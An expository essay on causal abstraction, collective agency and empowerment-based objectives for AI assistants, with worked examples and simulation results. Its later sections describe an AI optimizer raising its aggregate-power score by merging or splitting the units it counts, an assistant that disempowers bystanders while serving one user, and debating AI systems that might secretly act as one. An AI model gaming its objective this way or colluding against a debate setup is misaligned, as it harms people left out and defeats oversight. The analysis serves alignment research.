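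A causal model that combines several variables into one can hide differences in their effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that raised it with different diets gave contradictory results. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) explains that the total is the sum of a harmful kind of cholesterol and a protective kind, so two diets can raise it equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

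The proposed test compares two ways of making a change. You can make the change in the detailed model and then summarize the result in the coarse model's terms, or you can translate the change into the coarse model's terms and make it there. The coarse model is sound if both ways give the same probabilities for every change you care about. A model that uses total cholesterol fails because the effect of raising the total by ten depends on which kind of cholesterol rises.

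Whether a group can count as one agent depends on which changes you care about. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model with only the three group totals and the winner predicts the effect of any choice of advertisements. It works only because nobody can change one person's vote on its own. If someone could make the third voter vote yes, the coarse model couldn't represent that change, because it doesn't record how each person voted.

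An AI assistant can often act on one person, for example by locking Ben's switch. A coarse model that correctly predicts how a firm responds to prices and taxes may be unable to represent the actions the assistant is choosing between.

### The condition for a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the two-route test to mechanised games. The modeller starts with a detailed model, in which each member decides separately, and proposes a coarse one, in which a single variable stands for the group's decision. The modeller also specifies which detailed variables each coarse variable replaces, how to translate their values (call this τ), and how to translate changes to their mechanisms (call this ω). The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

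P_detailed( τ(outcomes) | y ) = P_coarse( outcomes | ω(y) )

The equation must also hold when nobody changes anything. If the detailed model has several solutions, the coarse model must yield the same set of distributions. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

The group's variable must also be an agent in the coarse model. This means there is some fixed utility for which its decision rule is rational in every situation, where "rational" usually means a best response. This requirement is empty on its own, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two situations. They also note that anything can count as an agent if the modeller allows any utility, so the result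 depends on which goals the modeller considers.

Their proof for the actor and critic follows this pattern. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.7 in state 1. The critic predicts a reward of 0.22 for action 0 and 0.64 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the two reward chances, the predictions become 0.58 and 0.16, and the actor picks action 0. A single agent that maximizes the reward itself would choose the same actions in both cases. The proof covers all other values of these probabilities. But the single-agent model has no critic, so it can't represent a change to the critic alone. If an engineer froze the predictions at their original values and then swapped the reward chances, the actor would still pick action 1, while the single-agent model would wrongly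 predict action 0.

### Which firms pass

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no strong abstraction can turn a group into a non-trivial agent if no member's decision rule ever responds to changes elsewhere. A firm whose staff carry out a fixed plan whatever happens to prices or customers therefore cannot count as a non-trivial agent, however well they work together. It can count as one if the staff revise the plan when conditions change.

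The proof also requires the coarse model to keep all the information the members act on. Suppose the staff send an order by air whenever it is both urgent and foreign, but the coarse model records only whether orders are urgent. If the share of foreign orders rises, the model will show more of the urgent orders going by air, so the firm can look as if it is adapting even though the staff are following the same rule.

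Sharing a goal is not enough to make a group one agent either. Suppose two departments, which care only about their firm's gain, each choose ordering system 0 or 1. The firm gains 1 if both choose system 0, 2 if both choose system 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent would choose system 1 for both. But if both departments are on system 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the detailed model with two departments has two solutions, while the coarse model with one agent has one. Jørgensen and colleagues use this game to show that two agents with a shared utility can fail the test. The colouring rule in *Discovering Agents* would merge these departments into one agent.

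The pair passes if each department instead assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Each department then picks system 1, and the pair behaves exactly like one agent. In a real firm, a meeting or a manager's announcement could have the same effect.

Agreement on goals does not guarantee a good result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives examples in which people, called principals, delegate their decisions to agents, and the game's only equilibrium is arbitrarily bad for the principals. This happens even though each agent does exactly what its principal wants and the agents' preferences are as closely aligned as one likes.

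A firm with competing departments can fail the test in much the same way as one with cooperative departments. Suppose two departments must use the same software, and each prefers a different program. Each gets 2 if both use its favourite, 1 if both use the other's and 0 if they differ. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a standard game with these payoffs. It has three solutions: both use the first program, both use the second, or each picks its own favourite two-thirds of the time. In the third, they use different programs five times out of nine. A standing rule that settles such disputes would leave one solution, and the firm could then pass.

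A group can also pass without any such rule when its members compete. Suppose two departments of a firm share a server with 12 hours of capacity, and each one's benefit is the hours it uses multiplied by the hours left idle. In the only equilibrium, each uses 4 hours and gets 4 × 4 = 16. If each used 3, both would get 3 × 6 = 18. For any capacity c, each uses c/3 hours in equilibrium, which is what one agent would choose to maximize c(x + y) − x² − y² − xy, where x and y are the departments' hours. The firm therefore counts as one agent because it responds to changes in capacity as one agent would, but it pursues a goal that neither department has and that leaves both worse off than they could be.

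People who have nothing to do with one another can also count as one agent under the definition. Suppose the four employees with separate lights each have their own view of when their light should be on. A single agent maximizing the sum of their satisfaction would set every light as its owner does. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast a well-organized team with a "random assortment of individuals", so the definition is looser than the intuition behind it.

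### How closely a group resembles an agent

Few real groups will satisfy the equation exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how nearly a group does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The coarse model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form. The simulation then reduces each citizen's a by some amount, as a tax or a campaign might, and a neural network learns to translate these reductions into changes in the country's preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others.

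They compared the coarse model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change. The share of the baseline's error that the coarse model removes is their measure of the degree of collective agency.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the sum of citizens' reported utilities | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
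| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Lets a randomly drawn citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the top row, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. Adding up citizens' utilities of the assumed form gives another utility of that form, so the country is exactly one agent. The remaining 5% is therefore the network's learning error, and other groups' scores probably include some of this error too. Under median voting, each citizen's preferred level falls at a different rate as total pollution rises, so the median citizen can change from one situation to the next. The country then has no fixed preferences of the assumed form, but it comes close to having them.

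The result for the random dictator is harder to interpret. Once the simulation has drawn a citizen, the country does exactly what an agent with that citizen's preferences would do, but the one-agent model fails because the next draw brings a different citizen. If the same citizen decided every time, the country's utility would be that citizen's utility, and the model would be exact. By this measure, a permanent dictatorship is closer to being one agent than a country that votes by median.

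The score also depends on which changes the researchers sample and which form of utility they assume. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the right measure of approximation depends on the context. They call the simulation a proof of concept and have not yet tested the method on groups of language-model agents. Their models describe only equilibria, so they would not capture two departments that never stop changing their policies in response to each other.

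### Acting as one and counting as one

Testing whether a group's behaviour can be predicted as that of one agent doesn't settle whether an AI should enlarge the group's options, because that depends on whom the options serve. If the boss controls all four of the firm's light switches and responds to changes in a consistent way, the firm passes the test perfectly, because the other three employees have no choices left that could make its behaviour less predictable. The firm also passed when each employee had a switch and a separate goal, so the test result is the same before and after three people lose all their control.

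In the voting simulation, the coarse model leaves out how each citizen's preferences affect the result. When a country maximizes the sum of utilities, a change in any citizen's preferences shifts the result. Under a median vote, a change matters only if it moves the median, and under a permanent dictator only the dictator's preferences matter. The detailed model includes these differences, but the coarse model has just one agent per country. That agent can choose among the same pollution levels in every case, so the country's empowerment is the same under a vote and under a dictator.

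Jørgensen and colleagues don't suggest that collective agents deserve more options, and in some of their cases, finding that a group acts as one agent would be a warning. For example, one proposal for supervising AI has two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. It depends on the systems being real opponents, so evidence that they acted as one agent would be a reason to stop trusting the debate.

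*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the collective, legal and moral sides of agency as distinct, and notes that collective responsibility is contested in both law and ethics. It cites the philosopher Christian List, who defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has a view of how they should be and can act on both. This definition requires more than predictable behaviour. *Explaining collective agency* objects to treating organizations as black boxes and defends an account that looks at their members' beliefs and intentions. On such a view, the boss's firm and a partnership of equals could differ as agents even if they always acted alike. An AI would then need information about the people inside the firm, which the coarse model discards.

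There is also a case against counting only individuals, as the safe with two keys showed, and it is stronger when many people are involved. Take one of the 99 voters, and suppose the AI models every other voter as a coin toss. That one voter changes the result about 8% of the time and has about 0.0047 bits of control over whether the proposition passes. The scores of all 99 voters add up to about 0.46 bits. If 33 of them agree to vote together, the group decides the result almost every time and has nearly 1 bit of control.

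Suppose the AI is considering a plan that would leave those 33 people without a vote. Each of the remaining 66 becomes slightly more influential, with a score of about 0.0070 bits, and their scores still add up to about 0.46. An AI that adds up individual scores would count almost no loss from disenfranchising a third of the voters, while an AI that also scored the group would count a loss of nearly 1 bit. The group's score, like an individual's, depends on how the AI models the other voters. If the other two groups also vote as blocs, each choosing by a coin toss, the first group decides the result only half the time and scores about 0.19 bits.

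Individual scores can reflect some benefits of cooperation if the AI's model of the other people includes their help. Shah and colleagues ran a version of their linked pendulums in which the agent on the right worked to raise the empowerment of the agent on the left. The more force the helper had, the weaker the left agent could be and still reach high empowerment. Individual scores capture the benefit when it appears in something one agent observes and partly controls. They miss the influence of the 33 voters, which depends on an agreement among all of them.

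Failing the test doesn't settle whom to count either. The two departments stuck on ordering system 0 fail it because they haven't coordinated, but they can move the firm to system 1 only by acting together. An AI that scored only groups already acting as one would overlook this pair. Scoring the pair jointly would count the better outcome as within their reach, but would still give the AI no reason to arrange the meeting they need, because their joint empowerment is the same whether or not they coordinate.

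## What happens when the designers stipulate who the agents are?

An AI can have an accurate model of a firm and still have no way to tell whether to score the firm or the people who work there. The designers can settle this by listing the agents before the AI starts. The list rests on their judgement and not on anything the AI has found, but methods that search for agents also depend on people's choices, such as which variables go into a causal graph or how much leakage a Markov blanket may have. Arguably, no method could avoid such choices.

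### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to choices that an observer makes beforehand. They start from a standard definition, under which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to those goals. An observer can't check any of these conditions without a prior commitment, and the four commitments together make up a reference frame:

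- a boundary between the inside of the system and the outside
- a reference point, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own actions
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Their example for the boundary is the physicist Niels Bohr's case of a person with a stick. The stick is part of how the person acts and observes when they use it to feel their way across a dark room, but it is just another object when they pick it up to look at it. Computer programs raise the same problem. If a program uses a neural network, which processes its input in successive layers, we can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. In the second case, the earlier layers belong to the program's environment.

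The other commitments matter similarly. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, so an observer needs a principle for ruling that goal out. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine whether a causal model contains an agent.

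Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work. Their examples show that the answer depends on the frame. This doesn't establish their stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Some frames are better than others once designers know what they want the score for. For example, only a boundary at the hand gives an assistant a reason to fix the wheelchair's broken cable.

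### What changes with the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, works out which quantities depend on the boundary in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Suppose a program plays a video game and shrinks each image of the screen before processing it. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program does the same thing either way. But the best possible policy and its expected future reward can differ, because a policy that starts from the full image can respond to details that the smaller image lacks. The Bellman error can also differ. It is a standard measure of how inconsistent a program's predictions of future reward are from one step to the next.

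Two descriptions of the same program can lead to very different guarantees about its reward. Suppose there are two equally likely situations and only one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. It earns 0.5 on average however the boundary is drawn. If the boundary is drawn so that the two situations are distinct, the prediction is wrong each time, and a standard theorem guarantees only an average reward of at least −0.5. If the boundary is drawn so that there is a single situation with a random reward, the prediction equals the expected reward, and the same theorem guarantees at least 0.5.

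Jiang also points out that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary. Anyone can run the policy many times and take the average without deciding where the program ends. The best achievable reward does depend on the boundary, because it is a maximum over policies and the boundary determines which policies are available. Empowerment is also a maximum, taken over the actions on one side of a boundary, so people can agree on how often the lamp lights when Ana and Ben flick their switches and still disagree about how much control Ana has.

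Drawing the boundary too generously can also credit someone with abilities they lack. In a simulated game, an expert program may be able to read the state of the random-number generator and so foresee every "random" event. Jiang shows that the expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner that sees only the screen. An empowerment maximizer that knows Ben's switch position could make a similar mistake by scoring Ana as though she knew it too, which would credit her with control she can't use.

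Even an agreed boundary doesn't settle which side is the person. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define the interface between an agent and its environment as a set of actions and a set of observations. If the two sets are swapped, the agent and the environment trade places. They define an agent's plasticity as the extent to which its observations can shape it, and prove that this equals the environment's empowerment. When a person uses a phone, for example, the phone's actions are its notifications and its observations are the person's taps. If an AI scored on the person's empowerment had the two sides the wrong way round, it would raise its score by making the person respond more reliably to notifications.

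The same authors speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. This would be a poor way to list the people an AI should help because, like the causal test, it would drop the three employees as soon as the AI moved their switches to the boss's desk. If the designers fix the list in advance, the employees stay on it.

### Choosing the frame that predicts best

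In their paper on frames, Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but they suggest that one could adapt a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He held, roughly, that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. The rule would select frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

A rule that selects frames by prediction would pick out persons only some of the time. Suppose an employee follows the boss's instructions 99 times out of 100, though she could refuse at any time. Once the AI knows the instruction, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about each of her choices, so treating her as an agent with her own goals can improve each prediction by at most that much. She still has 1 bit of control over her switch. The rule could leave her out because she is obedient, even though empowerment is supposed to measure what she could do.

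Larger units can also be more useful for prediction. In the voting simulation, one agent per country was often enough to forecast pollution. Only someone who wanted to know what happens when a particular citizen loses the vote would have to model that citizen separately. The most useful frame therefore depends on which predictions people want. An AI meant to help persons needs predictions about persons, and its designers have to build in that requirement.

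*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the objection that if an outside agent has to define a system's boundary, an infinite regress follows. This is a problem for a theory of what agents are, but less of one for designing an assistant, because the designers can say whom they mean without having a theory of themselves.

### A fixed list of humans

Heitzig and Potham give the fullest design of this kind, replacing channel capacity with a measure of the goals a person can attain. Their world model contains one robot and a given set of humans. For each human, it specifies the available actions, a set of possible goals, and how that person would behave when pursuing each goal. The robot doesn't try to learn which goal anyone actually has.

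The designers build the objective in steps, starting with goal-attainment capability, C. A goal is a set of states, such as those in which a certain light is on. If the goal already holds, C is 1. Otherwise, C is its expected value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore roughly the probability that the person will reach the goal, discounted for delay.

Individual power, I, combines the capabilities over all of a person's possible goals:

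I = log₂ Σ over goals of C^ζ

The parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which makes a few reliable options worth more than many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. In the corridor with four doors to four rooms, suppose that reaching each room is a goal and that there is no discount. The person can reach any room with certainty, so the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits, the same as their empowerment. In the version where each door leads at random to one of two rooms, the person reaches the room they want only half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so their power is 0 bits, although their empowerment is still 1 bit.

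The last step combines the individual scores into the aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ over humans of 2^(−ξ · I)

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under individualism, P depends only on the power of individual humans, so a firm has no score of its own. Under anonymity, P doesn't depend on who has which amount of power. Under inequality aversion, moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger person doesn't become the weaker of the two. Another axiom requires that adding an infinitely powerful person not change P, which keeps the focus on people with little power. Together with some technical conditions, the axioms leave one free parameter, ξ (xi), which sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality.

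In the firm with four lights, an AI that added up the scores had no preference between giving each employee a switch and giving the boss all four, but an AI using P prefers separate switches. Here each person's power is their bits of empowerment, and ξ is 1. With a switch each, all four employees have 1 bit, so the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × ½ = 2 and P is −1. If the boss has all the switches, the boss contributes 1/16 and each of the other three contributes 1, so P is −log₂ 3.0625, or about −1.61. Giving the boss more lights doesn't change the preference, because even with unlimited lights P could only approach −log₂ 3, or about −1.58.

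The formula protects people less than this example suggests, because the protection depends on how many others stand to gain. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 so that no gain to another person could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but this holds only when one other person gains. The 2026 version gives the general rule that gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can't make up for the loss of a person's last bit, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1 and three people, the AI would take one person's only switch if it could then give the other two more than four options each. To rule this out when a thousand others might gain, ξ would have to be about 10, and for a million about 20. At such values the AI would ignore almost everyone except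 the least powerful person. The right setting for ξ therefore depends on how many people are on the list.

The two-key safe shows a limit of scoring only individuals. P rises from about −0.68 with two keys to about −0.58 with a single key in one person's hands. At ξ = 1, the AI would remove the second key despite its aversion to inequality. It would keep both keys only if ξ were above about 2.3.

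In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could define the collective power of any group through the goals it can attain together, and then base P on the power of every group, including groups of one. The designers would then not have to choose between the firm and its staff. The four employees form fifteen groups. Again using bits as a stand-in for power, P is about −2.02 with separate switches and −2.91 with all of them on the boss's desk, so the AI still prefers separate switches. But it also still prefers a safe with one key to a safe with two, because P is −1 with one key and about −1.07 with two. The number of groups roughly doubles with each added person. A town of 99 voters has more than 10²⁹ of them, so in practice someone would have to select the groups that matter.

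The footnote doesn't develop the idea further, and the published tests don't address it. In the 2025 version, a robot had to help a single simulated human on a small grid, where a locked door kept the human from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without being told that the human wanted to get through. This is good evidence that the measure of individual power can produce useful help. But the test included only one human, so it couldn't show how the AI divides power between people.

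### What a list of names leaves open

A list of people doesn't specify which actions and observations belong to each person, so the questions about the stick, the phone and the wheelchair remain. In Heitzig and Potham's design, the designers must also choose each person's possible goals, and changing those goals can reverse the AI's decision even if the list stays the same.

Suppose all four lights start off, each employee acts once, and the AI knows nothing about the others' intentions. In one version, each employee has two possible goals, for their own light to be on or off. In the other, each of the sixteen patterns of lights is a separate goal. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discount, P has the following values.

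| Possible goals | Each employee has a switch | The boss has all four |
|---|---|---|
| Own light on, own light off | −1.00 | −1.54 |
| Each pattern of the four lights | −1.70 | −1.53 |

The AI leaves the switches where they are if people's goals are about their own lights, but moves them to the boss's desk if the goals are about patterns of lights. An employee with one switch can get a particular new pattern only one time in eight, because colleagues control the other three lights. Losing the switch therefore lowers the employee's power under this measure only from about 0.30 bits to 0.08, while the boss's power rises from 0.30 bits to 4. With ξ set to 2, the AI again prefers separate switches, but only slightly.

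Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a set of goals can be misspecified or manipulated, for example if it splits some goals into many more variants than others. In an appendix they consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set. The second row of the table is close to that option. The result then depends on how finely the world model divides up the states, which people still have to decide. Heitzig and Potham also list the model's level of detail, the choice of goals and the model of human behaviour among the places where convenient errors could lead to wishful thinking.

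The number of options a robot offers someone depends on its model of how that person behaves. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options to someone who tends to choose well but sometimes makes mistakes, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. With ζ = 2, a person with β = 3 would get about 19 options and one with β = 2 about 6. This is sensible if the estimate of β is right, since too many options can get in someone's way. If the robot underestimates β, it will offer the person fewer options and count this as empowering them.

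Heitzig and Potham also write that in very large contexts, questions of population ethics and of "who counts as human" are likely to arise, as they do in theories of welfare. The formula for P raises one such question, because every additional person with limited power adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P. If a fifth employee joined the firm with a switch and a light of their own, P would fall from −1 to about −1.32, although nobody had lost anything. An AI that could influence how many people there are would therefore have a reason to keep the number down. The designers could close the list of people, but then it would omit everyone born after they wrote it.

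Leaving someone out has a more immediate effect. If only the boss is on the list, P is the boss's own power, which is 1 bit when each employee has a switch and 4 bits when the boss has them all. The AI would move the switches to the boss's desk, and no amount of inequality aversion would prevent it, because the formula covers only the people on the list.

### When the assistant serves one person among several

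Most assistants are designed to count only one person as an agent. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots, which makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organize their own work. The assistant can do this without intending it or even knowing about it, because it treats the colleagues' lost flexibility as just a change in the environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses this example to introduce its simulations, which measure the harm caused by leaving other people out.

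The simulations take place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square by the shortest route, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. In one condition it maximizes the user's empowerment, and in the other it infers the user's goal and acts on it. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They count a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander ends up with less empowerment than it would have with an assistant that moves at random.

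| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander therefore lost control in roughly a quarter to a half of the layouts when the assistant maximized empowerment, and in half to nearly all of them when it inferred goals. The differences between the two objectives are too small to be reliable in the first two rows but clear in the last two. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The researchers suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

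Recordings of the worst layouts show how this happened. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but never did, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. It had no reason to help someone whose options it wasn't scoring, and it did nothing that resembled an attack.

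These percentages come from a particular kind of small world. The program that generates the layouts starts the user where boxes can trap them, so the assistant's help matters a great deal. The results also depend on the baseline, since comparing against an assistant that moves boxes at random is different from comparing against no assistant. The score counts only how much a person's first move affects their own position three steps later, not anything else they can change. Unlike real people, the simulated bystanders never adapt to being blocked. The results are good evidence that an assistant serving one person can harm another without intending to, but they are not an estimate of how often real assistants would.

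In the separate test with 110 layouts, where each person had to collect a key before entering the goal, serving only the user lowered the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts (96%), compared with at most 56% in the main experiment. Maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those 106 layouts, but the user reached fewer goals. The layouts in this test seem to involve unusually sharp conflicts, so the user might lose less elsewhere.

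The sum gave both people equal weight. The researchers note that choosing weights is difficult because there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and that whether a loss to the user is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is one answer, and it would probably take more from the user than the sum would. Suppose the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1. An action that left the user with 5 bits and the bystander with 0 would raise the sum from 4 to 5 but lower P (with ξ = 1) from about 0.68 to −0.04, so an AI that maximizes P would reject it. An action that left the user with 2 bits and the bystander with 1.5 would lower the sum to 3.5 but raise P to about 0.73, so the same AI would take one bit from its user to give the bystander half a bit.

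Under the anonymity axiom, the AI can't treat its user differently from anyone else. People may not want to buy an assistant like that, and some duties, such as a lawyer's to a client, require treating some people differently. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in an appendix. The AI would work for its current user, but only through actions that aren't expected to lower long-term aggregate human power below what it would be if power stayed at its present level. The scheduling assistant could then book rooms for the manager until the colleagues' losses outweighed the manager's gain. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this rule, and the AI would still need a list of the colleagues, including those the manager has never mentioned.

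## Can boundaries be drawn to favour a chosen answer, and what would prevent it?

Whoever writes the list of units can often decide what the AI does, without changing the people, the devices or the formula. Politicians do something similar when they gerrymander electoral maps. Suppose nine voters elect three representatives, one from each district of three, and five of the voters favour Green while four favour Blue. If two districts each have two Green voters and one Blue voter, and the third has one Green voter and two Blue voters, Green wins two seats. If the same voters are divided so that one district has three Green voters and the other two each have one Green voter and two Blue voters, Blue wins two seats.

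Choosing a partition closely resembles drawing electoral districts. The people in the world model correspond to the voters, and the units correspond to the districts. Scoring a unit is like counting the votes in a district, and aggregating the scores is like counting the seats. Changing the partition can change the preferred action even when the people stay the same, just as redrawing districts can change who wins an election with the same voters.

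A firm with four employees can have either four switches or a dial with 32 positions. The AI can partition the employees into units in fifteen ways, from a single unit to four separate ones. If it adds up the units' scores and models everyone outside a unit as random, the switches total 4 bits under every partition. The dial totals 5 bits if the whole firm is one unit and 0 bits under the other fourteen partitions, so someone who wants the dial has to get the AI to treat the whole firm as one unit.

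The comparison can be much closer. Suppose the dial has only three positions, each employee types 0, 1 or 2, and the AI treats the numbers typed outside a unit as known. Every unit then scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, however many people it contains, so the total is 1.58 times the number of units. That is more than the switches' 4 bits under the seven partitions with three or four units, and less under the eight with one or two. Under any of those seven, the AI would replace a panel that can show sixteen patterns with a dial that can show three numbers.

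Geographers have the same difficulty even when nobody is trying to rig the figures, and they call it the modifiable areal unit problem. The statistics for an area depend on how large its zones are and where their borders run. If all 1,000 inhabitants of a ten-square-kilometre region live in one of those square kilometres, the region's density is 100 people per square kilometre. If a statistician divides the region into ten equal parcels and averages the density that each inhabitant experiences, the figure is 1,000. Dividing the parcels further can raise this second measure, called population-weighted density, but can never lower it. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P has a similar one-way bias, but towards larger units.

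### Merging raises one score, and splitting can raise another

P is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all units, where I is a unit's power in bits and ξ sets the strength of inequality aversion. Heitzig and Potham define P for individual humans. An AI that applied P to units of its own choosing could raise it by merging any two units, provided the merged unit had at least as much power as the stronger of the two and the other units' scores stayed the same.

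For the proof, let the two units have I₁ and I₂ bits, with I₁ ≥ I₂, and let the merged unit have I_m bits. The other units together contribute R to the sum.

Before the merger: S = R + 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂)

After the merger: S′ = R + 2^(−ξI_m)

If I_m is at least I₁, the term 2^(−ξI_m) is no larger than 2^(−ξI₁). The sum S therefore falls by at least 2^(−ξI₂), which is positive for any finite I₂. Since P = −log₂ S, P rises.

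With ξ = 1, two units of 1 bit each give ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. Counting them as one unit of 2 bits gives ¼, so P is 2, although nobody has gained an option. For the firm with four switches, P is −1 if the AI counts each person separately, 1 if it counts two pairs and 4 if it counts the whole firm. To raise P from −1 to 4 without regrouping anyone, the AI would have to take each of the four employees from 2 options to 64 (6 bits).

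The condition that a merged unit score at least as high as its stronger member is easy to meet. For channel capacity, the merged unit meets it if it observes as much as that member, because it can always take the same actions while the other member's action stays fixed or random. The same holds for Heitzig and Potham's measure if the merged unit also keeps the stronger member's possible goals and the AI doesn't model it as more error-prone. Merging can raise P even when the condition fails. With ξ = 1, merging two units of 3 bits each raises P as long as the merged unit has more than 2 bits.

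Stronger inequality aversion makes the problem worse. When two units of 1 bit merge into one of 2 bits, P rises by ξ + 1. If designers raised ξ from 1 to 10 so that gains to a thousand people couldn't outweigh the loss of one person's last choice, the reward for this merger would rise from 2 bits to 11.

Heitzig and Potham's axiom of individualism, under which P depends only on the power of individual humans, rules all this out as long as the list of humans is fixed. The axiom gives no protection if the AI finds the units itself, because the formula treats whatever it receives as an individual. None of the other axioms compares two ways of grouping the same people. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that larger problems might call for "coarse-grained" states, actions and groups of humans. That may well be necessary for computing the score in a city, but the list would then no longer be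 fixed.

A plain sum, by contrast, does not rise when the switches are regrouped, but it can rise when a group is split into separate agents. If the AI measures each person's control by treating the other's pick as known, Ana and Ben have 1 bit over their lamp as a pair and 2 bits in total as two separate people. The table shows both aggregates for the firm, in bits and with ξ = 1.

| Device | Aggregate | Four persons | Two pairs | One firm |
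|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switches | P | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 32-position dial, others' numbers known | Sum | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 32-position dial, others' numbers known | P | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 32-position dial, others' numbers random | Sum | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 32-position dial, others' numbers random | P | −2 | −1 | 5 |

P favours the firm in every case. The sum favours persons when the AI treats colleagues as known and the firm when it treats them as random. Splitting a unit into k parts can multiply the sum by at most k, because no part controls more than the whole.

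Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of manipulation in weighted voting, where each player has a number of votes and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. They measure a player's power by how often its votes turn a losing group into a winning one. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies players who split their votes between two identities. If three players have 2 votes each and the quota is 6, each has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two players with 1 vote each, winning still takes all the votes, so each of the four players has a quarter of the power and the splitter has half in total. With a quota of 5, the same split cuts the splitter's share from a third to a sixth on one standard index. The paper proves that splitting in two can at most double a player's share, and that deciding whether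 a player can gain by splitting is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that for two common indices the question is probably harder still, for merging as well as splitting.

Computational difficulty would do little to stop boundaries from being drawn to favour a chosen answer in an empowerment maximizer. Four people can be grouped in only fifteen ways, and Aziz and colleagues describe efficient methods for many restricted cases of the problem they study. With P, no search is needed because every merger that meets the condition works.

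### Nobody has to intend it

An AI's boundaries between agents could shift in a favourable direction without the intent that a party has when it draws a partisan electoral map. This could happen because an optimizer raises a score and the boundaries are among the things it can affect.

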